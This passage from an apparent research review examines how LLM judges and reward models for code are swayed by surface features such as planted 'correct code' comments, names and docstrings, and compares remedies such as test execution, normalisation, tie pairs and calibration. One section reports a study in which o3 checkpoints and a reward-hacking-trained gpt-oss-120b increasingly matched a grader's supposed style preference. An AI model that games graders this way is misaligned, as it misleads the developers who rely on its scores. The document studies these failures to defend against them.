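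| Simplicity: correct programs simpler than the reference | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |

Style changed far more than speed. With both methods combined, the odds that a correct program was shorter than the reference rose about 56-fold, while the odds that it was faster rose about 1.4-fold. Most of the correct programs were already faster than the reference, which left less room to improve. Brevity is also easier to learn, because a model can shorten almost any program but may have to find a new algorithm to make one faster.

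Yin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by DPO works best for speed, but the evidence for this is weak. The combination beat fine-tuning alone for four of the six models on the share of problems solved with a faster program than the reference, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two problems out of 500.

The simplicity training didn't make the models less correct. After fine-tuning on the simpler programs, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 22.8% of the problems with a program that was both correct and simpler than the reference. Its overall solve rate was therefore at least 22.8%, up from 20.8% before training, and the same comparison shows a gain for all six models. This is probably because both programs in each pair appear to have been correct, so the models practised writing correct code while they learned the style. Training on pairs in which the preferred program was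 simple but faulty could have made the models less correct.

### Writing in the style that a grader is thought to prefer

A generator might also adopt a style because it has learned that a grader likes it, even if that style never earned it a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the automatic grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse, then had both copies write code and compared how often each used comprehensions. They repeated the test with single or double quotation marks and with two ways of handling errors, and also with OpenAI's leadership and European law in place of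 users.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and European law, the models' choices changed much less over the run. The trend toward the grader's supposed preference was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on a set of longer programming exercises.

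Other researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards. Across the three conflicts involving the grader, this version's rate of using comprehensions was on average 86 percentage points higher when the grader supposedly preferred them, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version. In Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the difference from 2 to 15 points.

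These style choices don't affect whether a program works, so the experiment can't show that models would give up correctness to match a grader's style preferences. The researchers also implanted the beliefs instead of training the models on a judge with a real style bias. But the results suggest that a bias could also spread through public documents. If a model learns from them that graders favor comments, it may add comments even on tasks where nobody rewards them.

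### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a generator on a learned judge that had been measured to give higher scores for comments, then tracked the generator's test results and comments. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) came closest to using a learned judge of code. It trained a 14-billion-parameter generator on the results of unit tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The generator improved about as much as it did with known correct labels. But the reward came from running the programs, so comments couldn't affect it.

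The gap seems to be common in research on code quality. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, using a language model to help extract the data, and lists reward models for readability, speed or security among the least studied approaches. Of the 124 studies that trained a generator to improve code quality, 114 measured correctness but only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Most of them therefore can't show whether training for readability makes code slower or training for speed makes it harder to read.

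## What makes a judge depend less on the surface?

Running the program is the surest way to stop comments and names from affecting a verdict on correctness, because they don't change its output. When the program can't be run, removing comments and standardising names in every candidate protects against those features but slightly reduces accuracy. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to think up tests before judging made it less responsive to planted comments, but also worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Special training pairs for reward models look promising, though the evidence comes mostly from chat.

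### Tests that the judge only imagines

With Moon and colleagues' test-writing prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote at least three test cases from the task description alone, each with an input and the expected output. It then received the task, the program and the tests it had written, and reasoned about whether the program would pass them.

On Python programs, having the judge write tests first reduced the average change in accuracy across the six edits from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct code and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect code. False descriptions lost most of their effect, changing the judge's leniency by −0.36 with the direct prompt but by only about −0.10 with the tests. This makes sense because the judge wrote the tests before it saw the false comments, so it had already worked out what the program should do. The "correct code" label kept more of its effect, changing leniency by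 +0.32 with the direct prompt and +0.21 with the tests.

However, mean accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, and d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.87. To see whether the trade is worthwhile, we can use Moon and colleagues' figures to calculate how often the judge would choose the correct program from one correct and one incorrect candidate, by the same method as before:

| Which program is edited | Direct prompt | Tests first |
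|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 67% |
| "Correct code" on the incorrect one | 66% | 63% |
| Random names in the incorrect one | 66% | 63% |
| False description in the correct one | 66% | 65% |

The direct prompt does better in every row and on the other three edits. Some of these differences may be chance, but there is no sign that imagining tests leads to better choices, even when the edits favoured the wrong program.

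Most of the lost accuracy was on correct programs, which the judge accepted 63.8% of the time instead of 79.7%. Wrong expected outputs could explain this. If each expected output had a 90% chance of being right (an invented figure), all three would be right only 73% of the time. A judge that traced the code perfectly would then reject 27% of correct programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash may well have made such mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues showed it one correct and one incorrect test for a contest problem, it picked the correct one only 53.3% of the time, though their problems were harder than Moon and colleagues'.

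The judge also has to work out what the program would print. Lam and colleagues found that misleading text lowered performance on this task, so a comment can still interfere with a test that the judge only imagines running. Running the judge's own tests on a computer would remove errors in predicting what the program prints, but not errors in what the judge expects it to print.

### Running the program and showing the judge its output

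*BigCodeArena* is a public website where people compare code after running it. A user enters a request and two anonymous models answer. The site runs both programs in an isolated environment and shows both results at the same time, so that users don't reward the faster model. Users can try the programs and edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie or "both bad". In five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, excluding conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran.

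They used these votes to build BigCodeReward, a test of how well judges predict people's preferences. Fifteen models had to choose answer A, answer B or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the program's output as well. The output could be text or an image, such as a screenshot of a web page. These are some of the accuracies:

| Judge | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with output | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with output |
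|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

Seeing the code's output helped 13 of the 15 judges. The exceptions were the two InternVL3 models, which may have had trouble with the images. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design, where a screenshot is the natural output, but rose on problem solving, where the output is more often text.

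In the accuracies published in *BigCodeArena*, the average gain across all 15 judges was 6.5 points for problem solving, 2.9 for games and about 10 for diagrams, which gained the most. These figures don't support the paper's description of the gains on problem solving as relatively small. The problem-solving result matters more here because those tasks centre on logic and algorithms, while a person choosing between two web pages may reasonably vote for the better-looking one.

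The experiment doesn't show that seeing a program's output makes a judge ignore comments. The voters had seen the programs run, so a judge that saw only the code lacked information they had used. The labels also record preferences, not test results. To measure whether output reduces a judge's reliance on surface features, researchers would have to add a "correct code" comment to one of the programs and check whether the comment changed fewer verdicts when the judge also saw the output.

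If reliable tests exist, a developer can use them instead of the judge to check correctness. Bad tests can still reject good code, as in the two SWE-bench benchmarks, and any set of tests leaves most inputs untried.

### Timing a program at several input sizes

*BigCodeArena* made efficiency an optional category in its votes and acknowledges that it is hard to quantify. One run gives little information about how running time grows, so a better method is to time the program repeatedly while doubling the input. For large inputs, the time should roughly double if the program is O(n) and quadruple if it is O(n²). The double-loop version of `has_repeat` makes 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 different numbers and 1,999,000 on 2,000.

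The choice of input matters as much as its size. If the first two numbers are the same, the double loop stops after one comparison, however long the list is. Test lists with early repeats would make this O(n²) program look as if its running time hardly grew with the length of the list.

Small inputs can also hide how quickly the running time grows. The merge sort with `pop(0)` is O(n²), but its copying is so fast that it adds little time on short lists. Suppose that at 10,000 items the copying and the ordinary steps each take 0.04 seconds, in line with the earlier rough estimates. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 items would then multiply the running time by 2.4, close to the 2.2 expected of an O(n log n) sort. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 would multiply it by 3.8, which would reveal the quadratic growth.

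A judge could use these timings as it uses other output. If someone had chosen inputs large and awkward enough to expose the slow part of the code, the timings would correct a judgment based on the name `merge_sort` or a NumPy import.

### Removing comments and standardising names

Normalising code means rewriting every candidate in a standard form before the judge sees it. Here is a function before normalisation:

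```python
def average_age(ages: list) -> float:
    # Correct code. An age of -1 means "unknown".
    known = [age for age in ages if age >= 0]
    return sum(known) / len(known)
```

And here it is afterwards:

```python
def average_age(v0):
    v1 = [v2 for v2 in v0 if v2 >= 0]
    return sum(v1) / len(v1)
```

The two versions return the same averages, and both fail with a division by zero when no age is known. The second version leaves out the boast, but also the explanation of −1. If the task description also explains −1, the judge loses no information. Otherwise, it may treat the dropping of negative numbers as a bug.

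The renaming must give every reference to the same variable the same new name. A plain text search-and-replace on `age` would also change `average_age`, so a normaliser works from the syntax tree, a structured representation of the program. Renaming can still break code outside the function. A test that calls `average_age(ages=[30, 40])` will fail because the parameter is now `v0`. Lam and colleagues renamed variables this way for one of their edits and changed the test call to match.

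In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested such a normaliser on short Python programs from twelve models. It removed comments, docstrings and type annotations, renamed local variables and parameters, and standardised the layout. They then reran the tests on the programs from five of the models, and every program passed or failed as it had before.

They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between its own solutions and DeepSeek-V3's without telling it who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude Haiku's 63.4% of the time, which is 11.8 points lower. On normalised code the figures were 47.8% and 48.9%, so the preference disappeared.

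Favouring documented code seems to explain much of the original preference. Nearly all of Claude Haiku's solutions had docstrings, and the model also favoured documented code when it compared programs by Gemini and DeepSeek. After normalisation, the two solutions were identical for 72 of the 257 problems, compared with 2 before. The original solutions in the 70 newly identical pairs differed only in features that the normaliser removes, so a judge of correctness had no reason to prefer either one.

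Barkhordar and Thapa measured whose code the judges preferred, not how often they picked the correct program, so Jiang and colleagues' results give a better idea of the loss in accuracy. Removing the text around the code lowered their twelve judges' accuracy by about one point on average, on top of the one-point loss from removing comments described earlier. The loss varied between judges: RM-R1-14B, a model trained as a judge, fell from 66.5% with the full answer to 62.6% without comments, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 79.0% to 79.3%. Nobody had planted misleading comments in these answers. Where misleading comments are a risk, giving up a point or two of accuracy may be worthwhile.

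Normalisation also leaves some surface features in place, including the function's name, even if it is misleading, and text inside strings. Unused functions stay too unless the normaliser removes them separately. Length also remains a cue. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed Claude Haiku pairs of normalised programs and asked which one it had written, it picked the longer program in 64.5% of the pairs that matched its code with GPT-5's.

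A judge may also do worse on code that looks unlike its training data. *CM-Align* normalises code answers by removing comments, renaming variables and applying a standard formatter, so the result still looks like ordinary Python. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a more drastic change, removing line breaks from C and C++ code, lowered the performance of PDBERT by about 6.9%. PDBERT is a small model trained to find security flaws, and it had learned from code with line breaks. A developer who wants a reward model to score normalised programs should therefore train it on normalised programs too.

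Normalisation makes no sense when readability is the criterion, because it deletes most of what the judge should be rating. A developer who also cares about correctness can have the judge score that on the normalised copy and readability on the original.

### Training on pairs that differ in only one respect

To keep a reward model from learning to reward comments, developers can add training pairs that separate comments from correctness. Some pairs contain a working program and a copy with a small bug, with the working program labelled as better. Others contain the same program with and without comments, labelled as a tie.

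*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a training method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To create ties, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the reward model should score them equally, however they differ in style.

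Training on a tie minimises

−½ [log P(A preferred to B) + log P(B preferred to A)]

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart.

Such ties could lower the weight of comments in the earlier two-feature example, where an 80% win rate gave a weight of 1.39. Suppose a developer adds one tie for each pair in which both programs were correct, using two copies of a program that differ only in comments. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so the commented program's overall win rate falls to 65% and the weight of comments to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. With four ties for each original pair, the weight is 0.24. To get it to 0, the developer would also have to remove or relabel the original pairs, which would go too far if the score is supposed to include readability.

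Crome's published results are for reward models trained on general chat preferences. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method for reducing reliance on spurious features. Crome also did best on 21 of 23 kinds of edit from *reWordBench*, the test in which Wu and colleagues added comments such as "# bad" to programs.

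Much of Crome's advantage on edited answers comes from better accuracy in general. The edits still lowered its accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% for RRM. Crome also did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons on RewardBench's difficult chat questions.

Ties on unrelated questions also might not remove a bonus for comments in code, because a reward model could learn to give irrelevant programs a low score and still favour comments among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie that avoids this problem. They rewrote the worse answer to match the better one in quality but kept the worse answer's style. These ties did best on *reWordBench*, while ties on unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

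Code should suit this kind of training better than ordinary text. Srivastava and colleagues point out that paraphrasing an answer can change its meaning, but a script can add or remove comments without changing what the code does. Tests can also confirm that a planted bug makes the faulty copy fail. The developer still has to choose which surface features to vary, and training on ties that differ only in comments may not make the judge any less sensitive to long names or unused functions.

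### Asking about one criterion and swapping the order

Telling a judge to assess correctness isn't enough to stop it from rewarding readability. Barkhordar and Thapa told their judges to consider correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. Yet when Claude Haiku compared its own programs with DeepSeek's and only one program in a pair had a docstring, it picked that program 84% of the time. Some of those programs may have been better, so the 84% doesn't measure bias alone. But Claude Haiku's extra preference for its own documented code was about as strong when both programs passed their tests or both failed. Naming the criterion raised Themis-RM's accuracy on correctness by only about 1 point.

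Swapping the order of the programs and averaging the results cancels position bias but not the effect of a comment. It also doubles the number of times the judge has to run.

That drawback may be acceptable when a developer uses pairwise judging to choose among several programs, since one bad comparison can eliminate a correct program. Jiang and colleagues tested this use by counting a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one for the same problem. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. On the harder test, with programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger position bias.

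If the judge gives different answers in the two orders, the developer can treat the pair as a tie or run tests on it. A judge that gives the same answer in both orders may still be wrong, because a strong enough preference for comments will produce the same wrong answer both times.

### Calibrating the judge on programs with known results

A developer who has tests for some tasks can use them to measure how lenient the judge is and correct for it on the rest. With H and F again standing for the shares of correct and incorrect programs that the judge accepts, the correction is

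share of correct programs = (share accepted − F) / (H − F)

For GPT-4o on Moon and colleagues' unedited Python programs, H is 0.847 and F is 0.369. If GPT-4o accepts 60.8% of a code generator's programs, the formula gives 50% as the share that are correct.

The correction works only if the sample resembles the code that the judge will score. When every program starts with the comment "correct code" and half the programs are correct, GPT-4o accepts 70.6% of them. With H and F measured on programs without the comment, the formula estimates that 71% are correct, so it doesn't remove the error. With H and F measured on programs that have the comment, it again gives the true figure of 50%. A developer comparing two code generators should therefore calibrate the judge separately on each generator's programs.

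The sample also has to be fairly large. With 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs, uncertainty about H and F alone gives the corrected share a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin is wider for a judge that separates correct from incorrect programs less well, because H − F is smaller.

Calibration can correct an average in this way, but it can't be used to tell which verdicts were wrong. With a reward model or a judge that gives graded scores, the developer can also use the sample to choose a better threshold for accepting programs. A single threshold won't help if only some programs have a comment that raises their scores. Scoring each program in the sample with and without the comment would at least show how much the comment raises the score, and whether the other remedies have reduced that effect.

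The remedies address different failures:

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining tests | Some of the effect of false descriptions | Wrong expected outputs and tracing errors |
| Running tests | Effects of comments and names on correctness verdicts | Untested inputs and faulty tests |
| Timing several input sizes | Slow code that looks efficient | Slow cases that the inputs don't trigger |
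| Normalising code | Effects of comments, layout and local names | Length, structure and function names |
| Training on controlled pairs | A reward model's bonus for the features varied | Bonuses for other features |
| Naming one criterion | Confusion about what to judge | Cues that affect the judge anyway |
| Swapping the order | Position bias | Effects of comments and names |
| Calibrating on tested code | Biased estimates of how many programs are correct | Wrong verdicts on individual programs |
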